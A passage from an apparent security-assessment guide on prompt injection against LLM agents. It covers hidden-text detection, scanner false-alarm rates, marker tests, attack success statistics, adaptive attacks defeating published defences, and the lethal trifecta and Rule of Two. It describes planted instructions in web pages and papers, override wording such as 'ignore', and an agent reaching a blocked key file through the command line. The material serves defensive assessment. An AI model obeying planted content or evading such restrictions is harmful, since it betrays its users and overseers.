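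Software can run part of this comparison on every incoming file. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, recommends that journals turn each submission into an image, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare the result with the text extracted directly from the file. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages and reports words that are in the file but that OCR can't find on the page. The tool blurs low-contrast areas first, because OCR can pick out faint text that a person would miss. The comparison finds text hidden by styling or font tricks, but not instructions in plain view. If the model reads text in pictures, the check also has to look for words that OCR finds but the extracted text lacks.

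### What cleaning removes and what it leaves

Developers often say that their system "sanitises" its input. The word covers several treatments, and each leaves something behind.

| Treatment | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a web page to plain text | Headers, and usually comments and metadata | Text hidden by styling |
| Unicode normalisation (converting variant forms of a character to a standard one) | Variants such as full-width letters | Zero-width characters, look-alikes from other alphabets |
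| Deleting invisible characters | Characters that display as nothing | White or tiny text, look-alikes |
| Rendering the page and reading it with OCR | Comments, metadata, most styled text, font tricks | Text in plain view, faint text that OCR can read, text in pictures |
| Neutralising role markers and known phrases | Forged markers, familiar wording | The same request in other words |

Converting a page to plain text can make a model more likely to follow instructions hidden in it. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages with planted instructions, in four forms, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on the page's HTML code and 0.2% on the raw server response, probably because conversion to plain text removes signs in the code that a passage was hidden. Some models also failed to produce a usable answer on the longer inputs,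 but this happened in about a quarter of runs on the raw response, too few to explain the drop. A converter should therefore identify and remove hidden text before it discards the styling.

Normalisation mainly helps a filter recognise words, but it can also make the filter miss them. OWASP points out that on a server with Turkish settings, converting a capital "I" to lower case produces a dotless "ı", so a filter looking for "ignore" misses the capitalised word. Cleaning can also damage legitimate text, because ordinary Persian spelling and many emoji rely on zero-width characters. The assessor should therefore repeat the marker test after cleaning and include normal messages in each language that the organisation's customers use.

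### How common planted instructions are on the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of such instructions, used Gemini to classify the matches by intent, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, including research papers and articles about prompt injection.

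The remaining pages held pranks, requests to add context to summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files. Google considered these crude and found no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so that could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Three months is also too short to establish a trend.

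Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because a single site can put the same text on thousands of pages. Searches of two other services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, for example by making it produce random numbers, about 4,100 were meant to stop it from reusing content, and 13 were meant to extract data.

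These numbers are a lower bound. The researchers searched for known phrases in text, so they would have missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and anything inside a picture. A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give the archive a page without them.

The rate of eight pages in a million shouldn't reassure an assessor much, because it describes pages in an archive, and an attacker will choose a page that the target's system is likely to read. Some attackers also appear to be trying to make money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete PayPal payment details and steps for an agent to follow. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with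 hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These pages show that someone is trying, but not whether any agent has paid.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Academic publishing provides the clearest case of instructions hidden in ordinary documents. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers for any AI system that a reviewer might use. Lin found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv, with the instructions in white text or microscopic type. In ten, the instructions were only to give a favourable review. In three, they included an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

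Eighteen is a minimum, because authors could have hidden instructions in the version they submitted for review and removed them before posting the paper publicly. Some authors said they had only wanted to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't find this convincing, because a neutral instruction would work just as well as a trap, and these instructions all benefited the author.

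The effect of hidden instructions seems to depend on what the reviewer asks for. In an earlier experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

The academics responsible stood to gain from an automated judgement, and none of them needed to break into a system. Any organisation that uses a model to screen CVs, tenders or insurance claims receives documents from people in much the same position.

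The methods have since become harder to spot. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) lists later work on hiding instructions through font encodings, multilingual text and external resources. It also cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Comparing the visible text with the extracted text would not detect this, because the rewritten papers contain no hidden instructions.

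### What a scanner's alarms are worth

Many suppliers offer a scanner that looks for planted instructions in incoming content. Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 emails, of which 10 are malicious. The scanner detects 95% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%

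Only about one alarm in 106 is real because harmless emails outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to 1. Catching more of the malicious emails barely helps, since a scanner that caught all 10 would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.01%.

An assessor should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate before the detection rate, and ask what kind of content the supplier measured it on, because the rate varies with the content. OWASP notes that support tickets already contain instructions, so a scanner may need adjusting for them. For example, a customer might write "please ignore my previous email", which is almost exactly the wording that many filters look for. The retailer can measure its own rate by running the scanner on normal mail with blocking turned off. If 30,000 harmless emails produce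 no alarm, the true rate is probably below 0.01%.

If the scanner deletes whatever it flags, the retailer loses about 1,000 genuine emails to stop 9 or 10 malicious ones, and an average of one malicious email still gets through for every two batches of this size. The scanner may also catch fewer than 95% of malicious emails if an attacker rewrites the message until it passes.

A mistaken flag does much less harm if the email is withheld from the model but left in the staff's inbox. Employees then answer 1% of the mail by hand. The assistant could also process the email with its tools switched off. Automatically removing hidden text does even less harm when it is mistaken, since it usually removes only text the reader would never have seen, such as the invisible preview line in many marketing emails.

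**Alerting.** At three minutes per alarm, checking them all takes a person about 50 hours. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row is also quite likely to dismiss a real one. Unless the system holds each email until the review is finished, the model will already have processed it by then.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of alarms staff must review. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would see about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the second check is also an LLM, the email it examines may manipulate it too, as OWASP warns. Combining an alarm with a different kind of evidence is more reliable. A flagged email on its own can wait, but one followed by a tool call that no employee asked for needs immediate attention.

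## Testing whether the model follows planted instructions

If outsiders can reach the model and nobody would notice their instructions, the third question is whether the model will follow them. The assessor should assume by default that it will, because nothing inside an LLM enforces the boundary between instructions and data, and attackers succeeded against every model in the two large public competitions described below. If this assumption is wrong, the organisation will have some unnecessary restrictions, but if it wrongly assumes the model will resist, it may give the system powers that an attacker can then use.

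A single success proves that the model can follow a planted instruction, but even a hundred failures would rarely justify changing the "yes" to a "no", because the tester may only have chosen the wrong words. Tests are still worth running because they show which entry points are easiest to exploit, whether a new control made any difference, and whether a supplier's update has undone it. They can also convince a project team that thinks prompt injection is somebody else's problem.

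### A marker test

In a marker test, the reviewer plants a request for a harmless, recognisable action in something the model reads, then checks whether the action happens. This takes no machine learning knowledge. At the furniture retailer, the test could go as follows.

1. Get written permission from the system's owner and check the supplier's rules on testing. Use a copy of the system with its own search index, because a planted help article in the live index could affect real customers' cases.
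2. Choose a marker action that the assistant is able to perform and that ordinary work would never cause. The retailer could create a fictitious order and use a lookup of that order as the marker.
3. Add the request, in plain words, to otherwise normal content. For example, an email about a late sofa could also ask the assistant to look up the fictitious order.
4. Plant the request through each entry point in the table of sources: email text, attachment, resolved ticket, help article, order field and delivery note.
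5. Run two comparisons. Without the planted request, the marker should never appear. When a staff member asks for the lookup directly, it should appear every time. If it doesn't, the assistant can't perform the action and the test needs another marker.
6. Give the assistant a normal task, such as drafting a reply. Repeat this about 20 times for each entry point, in a new session each time, with several tasks and wordings.
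7. Search the logged tool calls for the marker, then delete the test content from the index and from any stored memory.

An action is a better marker than a word in the reply, because an assistant that merely quotes or reports the planted sentence will also repeat the word. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only when the target text appears in a real tool call. If the system has no tools, the planted sentence can describe the marker word without stating it. For example, if the planted sentence asks the model to end its reply with the capital of Portugal, an answer about a sofa that ends with "Lisbon" shows that the model followed the instruction.

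The log matters because a planted instruction can succeed without leaving any visible trace in the reply. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested four models and found that this can happen provided the agent returns to the user's task afterwards.

For every run, the tester should record the date, the exact model version, the system prompt, the settings, the active safeguards, the entry point, the planted text, the user's task and the result. Settings can greatly change the result. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that the developer, Anthropic, published with the model's release, compares models with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In coding tasks, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time with thinking and 17.44% without. In browser tasks, attacks succeeded more often with thinking,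 at 31.5% compared with 17.8% without.

The retailer's results might look like this.

| Entry point | Runs | Request reached the model | Assistant looked up the fictitious order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Attachment | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Resolved ticket | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| Delivery note | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The model follows planted instructions from emails and resolved tickets, which settles the question for those two entry points. The rate for resolved tickets is 5 out of 14 because the search didn't retrieve the ticket in six of the 20 runs. The model never followed instructions from attachments or delivery notes, but the test only tried a polite request, 20 times. The answer for those entry points is still "yes", because an attacker would try less polite wording.

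### Reading an attack success rate

Suppliers and researchers usually report the results of stronger tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal under stated conditions. The same model can have very different rates under different conditions. These are published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025.

| What the testers counted | Rate |
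|---|---|
| All attempts in a public competition | 0.5% |
| Selected attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| One attempt with a very strong attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 such attempts | 33.6% |
| Scenarios that somebody in the competition broke at least once | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 very strong attempts | 63% |

The competition figures and the 2.5% come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The others come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. All of these numbers are correct, but a supplier who wants to impress a customer will probably quote the first.

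An assessor who receives a success rate should ask the following.

1. What was the attacker's goal, and who decided whether an attack had achieved it? *INFUSE* (2026) scored the same attacks twice. An LLM acting as judge counted 19.6% as successful, and a set of fixed rules counted 15.4%.
2. What did the attacker know? Some tests show the attacker the whole conversation and the exact tool call to aim for. A stranger who emails the retailer would have to guess both.
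3. How many attempts does the figure cover? A rate per attempt will be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.
4. Which safeguards were on? A supplier may quote a figure for the bare model or for a product with filters around it, and the customer may be buying the other one.
5. Did the attacks come from a fixed list, or did the attacker adapt them to this model and its defences?
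6. What was the model doing? VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, with thinking on and safeguards off, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.
7. Did the system still do its work? In the *INFUSE* tests, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the retailer's support desk would be satisfied with that.

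### Two calculations

A low rate per attempt can become a high rate over many, as in the earlier example of a 1% chance that grew to about 63% over a hundred tries. In general, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Independence means that knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help you predict the next, which is rarely true of attacks. The formula can therefore be far off, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5.

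| Attempts | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because repeated attempts keep succeeding in scenarios that are easy to break and failing in those that are very hard. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 on computer use include an extreme case. With thinking on and safeguards off, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The 0.54% average therefore combines a rate of 7.5% in that scenario with zero in the other 13.

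The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. There may also be more attempts than it seems. An attacker has to plant a document only once, and every later session that retrieves it is another attempt, as with the retailer's resolved tickets. *AgentCanary* (2026) considers this persistence the main danger of indirect injection, since even moderate success rates add up as agents run more often.

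The other calculation concerns a test in which nothing succeeded. Suppose a supplier reports no successes in 300 trials. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1%, but the test can't rule out a rate just under that. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. For the 20 clean runs with attachments, the estimate is 15%, and the exact formula gives 14%.

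This bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Nobody can draw such a sample, because attackers choose their methods and tend to choose whatever the tests missed. Repeating attacks can also inflate the number of trials. If a tester ran 30 different attacks ten times each, the repeats help measure how well those 30 attacks work, but for attacks in general it is safer to count 30 trials rather than 300, which gives an upper bound of about 10%.

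*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August 2026. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test a setting in its coding agent that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If the 720 runs are treated as independent trials, this result puts the true success rate below about 0.4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. His page contained no instruction to do anything harmful, but he had arranged the content so that the model's own reasonable steps led to the harmful result.

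Both results can be correct. The firm measured how often its own attacks worked, and Rehberger used a different one.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks goes out of date as soon as developers can train against it. Testers can instead use an adaptive attack, which they revise in response to the defence.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that automates the revision of the planted instructions. The agent being tested can read and send email for a user. Its conversation so far is fictitious and mentions private information, such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if it only summarises the email.

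Software then repeatedly rewrites the email and keeps the changes that bring it closer to success. Two of Google's three search methods rely on the model's probability scores, which an outsider usually can't see, and the third uses only the text that the model produces. Google measures the final success rate over many different conversations, so an email that works in only one of them will score badly. The post gives no success rates, but a team can borrow its design, in which the goal is a specific harmful action, the user's request is ordinary, and the attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains.

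In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection, and two mainly with jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers chose an automated method suited to each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successful attacks by hand. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

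| Type of defence | Examples | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt that marks or repeats trusted instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training the model to resist injections | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that classify content as safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| The same | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running the model twice and comparing its tool calls | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

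With fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% for the two prompting defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different types of defence, so the adaptive rates don't rank them. But the rates do show that a good score against old attacks is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against new ones.

The attackers in this study had advantages that most real attackers lack. When attacking filters, for instance, the search program received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken at all and did not measure how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A filter can also disrupt the user's work even when it correctly catches an attack, because discarding a suspicious email also discards whatever the user needed from it.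 Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports a test in which an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack.

The same article describes research into why training against known attacks often disappoints. A team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH attacked a small model with two automated tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The team then retrained the model on these attacks. The version trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, with up to 19 of 40 tasks hijacked compared with 11. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but three of the team's four setups showed the same pattern. This is probably because the tools had reworded a few tricks thousands of times.

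The team got better results by also rewarding its attack tool for finding new techniques and teaching the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

### What the public competitions found

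Unlike automated tools, competitions bring in many people with different ideas. The largest of 2025 ran for a month in the spring and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model committed every type of rule-breaking that the organisers tested.

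Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat. Across all individual attempts, the success rate was only about 3.4% (62,000 successes). The gap between indirect and direct attacks still supports treating planted content as the more serious problem, particularly since indirect attacks succeeded most often at making agents take prohibited actions (36.8%).

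The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the goals with one attempt per goal, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. The models' size and general ability had little to do with how well they resisted, so "we use the most advanced model" doesn't answer the third question.

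Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition that tested only indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are lower than those of 2025, but the scenarios, models and definition of success all changed, so the difference doesn't measure progress. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, which makes the test harsher than most real attacks. They spread their effort unevenly, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a measure of how secure a model is in actual use.

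The study also found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Models therefore differ in resistance by more than luck, which is useful to know when choosing one. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre took part in the study, values such competitions for showing how systems hold up under real pressure. That pressure is increasing. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports prize money of $300,000 for a new series on AI agents.

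### The figures from late 2026

The newest models have much lower rates. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the indirect injection competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against the model with thinking on and no added safeguards, and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards.

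*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI scores of 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. This is a news site's account, so anyone planning to rely on the numbers should check them in OpenAI's own documents.

Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 4 models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports one for Moonshot's Kimi.

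| Model | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | A success within 15 attempts, extra safeguards off (Anthropic) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | Robustness score, higher is better (Cross) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | A success within 15 attacks (iAfrica) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | A success within 15 attacks (iAfrica) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Attack success rate (Fakti.bg) |
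| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | A success within 15 attacks (iAfrica) |

This table does not show that Claude Opus 5 is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, because the two figures come from different publications, several months apart, and may be based on different attacks. OpenAI's score runs in the opposite direction, so it has to be subtracted from 100, which gives 2.87%, but it is unclear what that is a percentage of. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. If the newer score has the same basis, it is weak evidence of how well the model resists attackers who adapt their methods.

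Comparisons between models can be misleading even within one developer's table. Anthropic switched off its own extra safeguards but tested rival models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. It also warns that one Gemini model's results aren't comparable because participants had used that model to develop the attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against Claude models, which could make other models look stronger than they are.

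The ranking of models also changes with the task. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude Opus 5 did best on the competition attacks, but Claude Sonnet 5 did better in coding and in the browser. Claude Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts on the competition attacks, but 29.7% per attempt in the browser without safeguards. Choosing it for browser work based on the competition result would be a serious mistake.

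Independent evaluators also have commercial interests. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, but it sells testing to the developers it ranks. The security company PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to successfully attack Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5%. The gap between 2% and 94% is too large to explain by differences between evaluators and is a good reason to avoid the weakest models, but a gap between 2.0% and 2.5% is too small to justify choosing one model over another.

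### Whether a low rate is good enough

Some people think the best models now resist planted instructions well enough for many uses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes this view because Anthropic's browser tests recorded no successful attacks. Models have indeed improved. Anthropic has stopped using the benchmark from the 2025 competition, which had defeated nearly every model within 100 attempts, because its models now score almost perfectly on it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the usual robustness tests have become too easy to tell its latest models apart. Anthropic also points out that real attackers don't know the target system in detail and risk detection each time they try. Most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on the public web are crude.

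Others hold that if the success rate is above zero, the system has to be designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low rate carries real risk. When Anthropic reported a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The zero in the browser tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. Attempts within one scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count 129 trials, and zero successes in 129 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. A month later, Rehberger attacked a product that had scored 0.00%.

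Which view applies seems to depend on who is attacking and how much harm one success could do. Suppose the retailer's model follows planted instructions in 0.2% of attempts. If 10 in every 100,000 emails are malicious, the retailer can expect one success in about five million emails. That is acceptable if the worst outcome is an odd draft that a staff member reads before sending. But someone with a grudge could use a script to send 500 different emails in an afternoon, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, again about 63%. If one success could refund every order or email out the customer list, the low rate doesn't help much.

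A low rate is therefore a good reason to prefer one model over another, and it can justify uses where following a planted instruction would do little damage and somebody would notice. If an action would be unacceptable even once, protection has to come from limits on what the system can do, however low the rate.

### When to hire a specialist

Most teams don't need a specialist to answer the third question, because they can assume the answer is yes. Hiring one is also a waste of money while a polite request is still enough to make the marker test succeed. A specialist is worth the money when somebody wants to rely on the model's resistance to planted instructions, for example by removing an approval step because the supplier's figures look good. It is also worth hiring one when an agent acts on its own and its mistakes would be expensive or permanent.

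The contract should ask for the following.

1. **Goals from this system.** "Make the assistant reveal another customer's address" is more useful than a generic list of harmful requests.
2. **Adaptive attacks by people who know the defences.** Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. On a selected set of scenarios, their human attackers together succeeded in all of them, and the automated search in 69%.
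3. **Tests of the deployed system, with each safeguard on and off.** Otherwise nobody can tell which safeguard is doing the work. The testers should also have time to practise against the safeguards.
4. **A count of distinct techniques.** As the Waterloo research suggests, thousands of successful attacks may be a handful of tricks in different words.
5. **Ordinary tasks alongside the attacks.** A system that refuses every suspicious email will have an excellent success rate and may be useless.
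6. **Raw results.** These should include attempts and successes for each scenario, the model version and settings, the full tool logs, and the hours that the testers spent.
7. **A retest with new attacks after the fixes.** If the testers only repeat the old ones, the developers may have blocked those exact sentences and nothing else.

The team should store successful attacks securely and run each one again several times whenever the supplier changes the model. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when repeated on the same model, so a single failure after an update doesn't mean that the update fixed anything.

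## Working out what a manipulated model could do

To answer the fourth question, the assessor assumes that the model follows every instruction the attacker gives, then lists what the model could read, change, send and trigger, and with whose permissions. This is similar to reviewing an ordinary user account. The findings don't depend on how well the model resists planted instructions, so they remain valid when the supplier replaces the model, provided the tools and credentials stay the same.

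### Walking through the permissions

The inventory already lists the system's tools and credentials. The assessor goes through them with five questions.

1. What could the model read? Count everything the credential can open, including records that the task never needs.
2. What could it change or delete? Stored memory and search indexes count, because later sessions read them.
3. What could it send, and to whom? Count any route by which text can reach another computer, even if nobody thinks of it as sending.
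4. What could it set off? Its output might start a script, a payment or another agent, or persuade a person to act.
5. Whose permissions does it use each time? It may act as the person who is signed in, or through a service account that belongs to the application.

If the assistant uses an employee's account, an attacker who manipulates it can do whatever that employee can do. This matters more for employees with a lot of access, such as the finance director. A service account can be worse, because it needs enough access to serve every user. For the furniture retailer's support assistant, the answers might look like this.

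| | What the assistant can do | Whose permissions | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open tickets, help articles, resolved tickets and orders | A service account that can open every order | Another customer's address in the draft reply |
| Change | Nothing directly, but its replies enter the search index when staff resolve the ticket | The nightly indexing job | A planted sentence that reaches later cases |
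| Send | Draft a reply, ask the carrier about a parcel | The staff member who sends the reply, and the key for the carrier's service | Data in a reply that nobody reads closely, or in a tracking request that accepts free text |
| Trigger | Influence what staff decide | The staff member's | A refund, because the draft says the customer is owed one |

The assistant has no tool for editing records or sending email, yet every row contains something to follow up.

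The most common mistake is to list what each tool is for instead of what its credential allows. Willison describes a test from November 2025 in which PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's file viewer blocked access to a file of access keys because the project had marked it as private. The model then printed the file from the command line, where the restriction didn't apply. Reviewers should therefore assume that any tool that can run commands or code has every permission of the account it runs under.

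An assessor can get good evidence of what a manipulated model could do by signing in with the agent's credential in a test environment and trying actions outside the agent's task. If the order database returns another customer's order, the model can get it too. If the assistant refuses in a chat to look up that order, the refusal doesn't show that the order is protected, because the assessment assumes that the attacker controls what the assistant agrees to do.

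### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination than on their own. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content, and the other two capabilities let the model carry them out.

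A single tool can have all three. GitHub's official connector for AI agents could read issues on public projects, where anyone can file them. It could also read private projects and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private material. More often, the combination arises when someone connects several tools that each look harmless. Willison blames this partly on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that makes it easy to connect tools from different sources to one model. The assessor should therefore check for the trifecta across everything available in a session, and check again whenever someone adds a tool.

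OWASP AI Exchange's version is slightly more precise because it requires the attacker's text to reach the session of a user who has access to the data the attacker wants. The last column of the table of sources therefore matters here too. If every session uses the same service account, and that account can read all the data, reaching any session is enough.

Willison lists 17 cases in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. But a vendor can only fix its own product, so customers who combine tools from several vendors have to remove one of the three capabilities themselves. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

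### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who gets an agent to cancel every open order has stolen no data, and a review that looked only for the trifecta could miss the problem. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful changes. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

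- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering anything that persists, such as a record or a setting. A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context, and a new session starts with none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

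Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Suppose a spam email tells the assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. The developers could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it where there is no sensitive data. They could also restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. Each change stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful in a different way.

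| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Theft of private data | Theft, and harmful changes to sensitive systems |
| What the agent needs access to | Private data | Private data or any sensitive system |
| What the agent can then do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Advice when all three are present | Remove one | Remove one, or supervise the agent |
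| An agent that can read customers' emails and cancel orders, but send nothing | Outside its scope | Needs supervision |

An agent may also change its configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems with communication disabled. Whatever it read on the web is still in its prompt after the switch. The restriction therefore has to block changes to internal systems as well as messages, or an instruction planted on a web page could still make the agent alter an internal record.

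### Objections to the rule

Willison first welcomed the Rule of Two for covering what the trifecta leaves out, then objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled any pair of properties "safe" (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). He argued that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta security researcher who co-wrote the rule, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can write and communicate freely only in places that don't matter, such as a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

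The reply keeps the rule valid, but someone still has to decide what counts as sensitive, which is the hard part. Few people would call the retailer's index of resolved tickets sensitive, but an attacker who can write to it can reach every employee with a similar ticket.

An agent with only A and B can also do damage. Meta considers misinformation in an answer a less serious outcome, and the rule doesn't address it, but it is the main risk for the CV screener.

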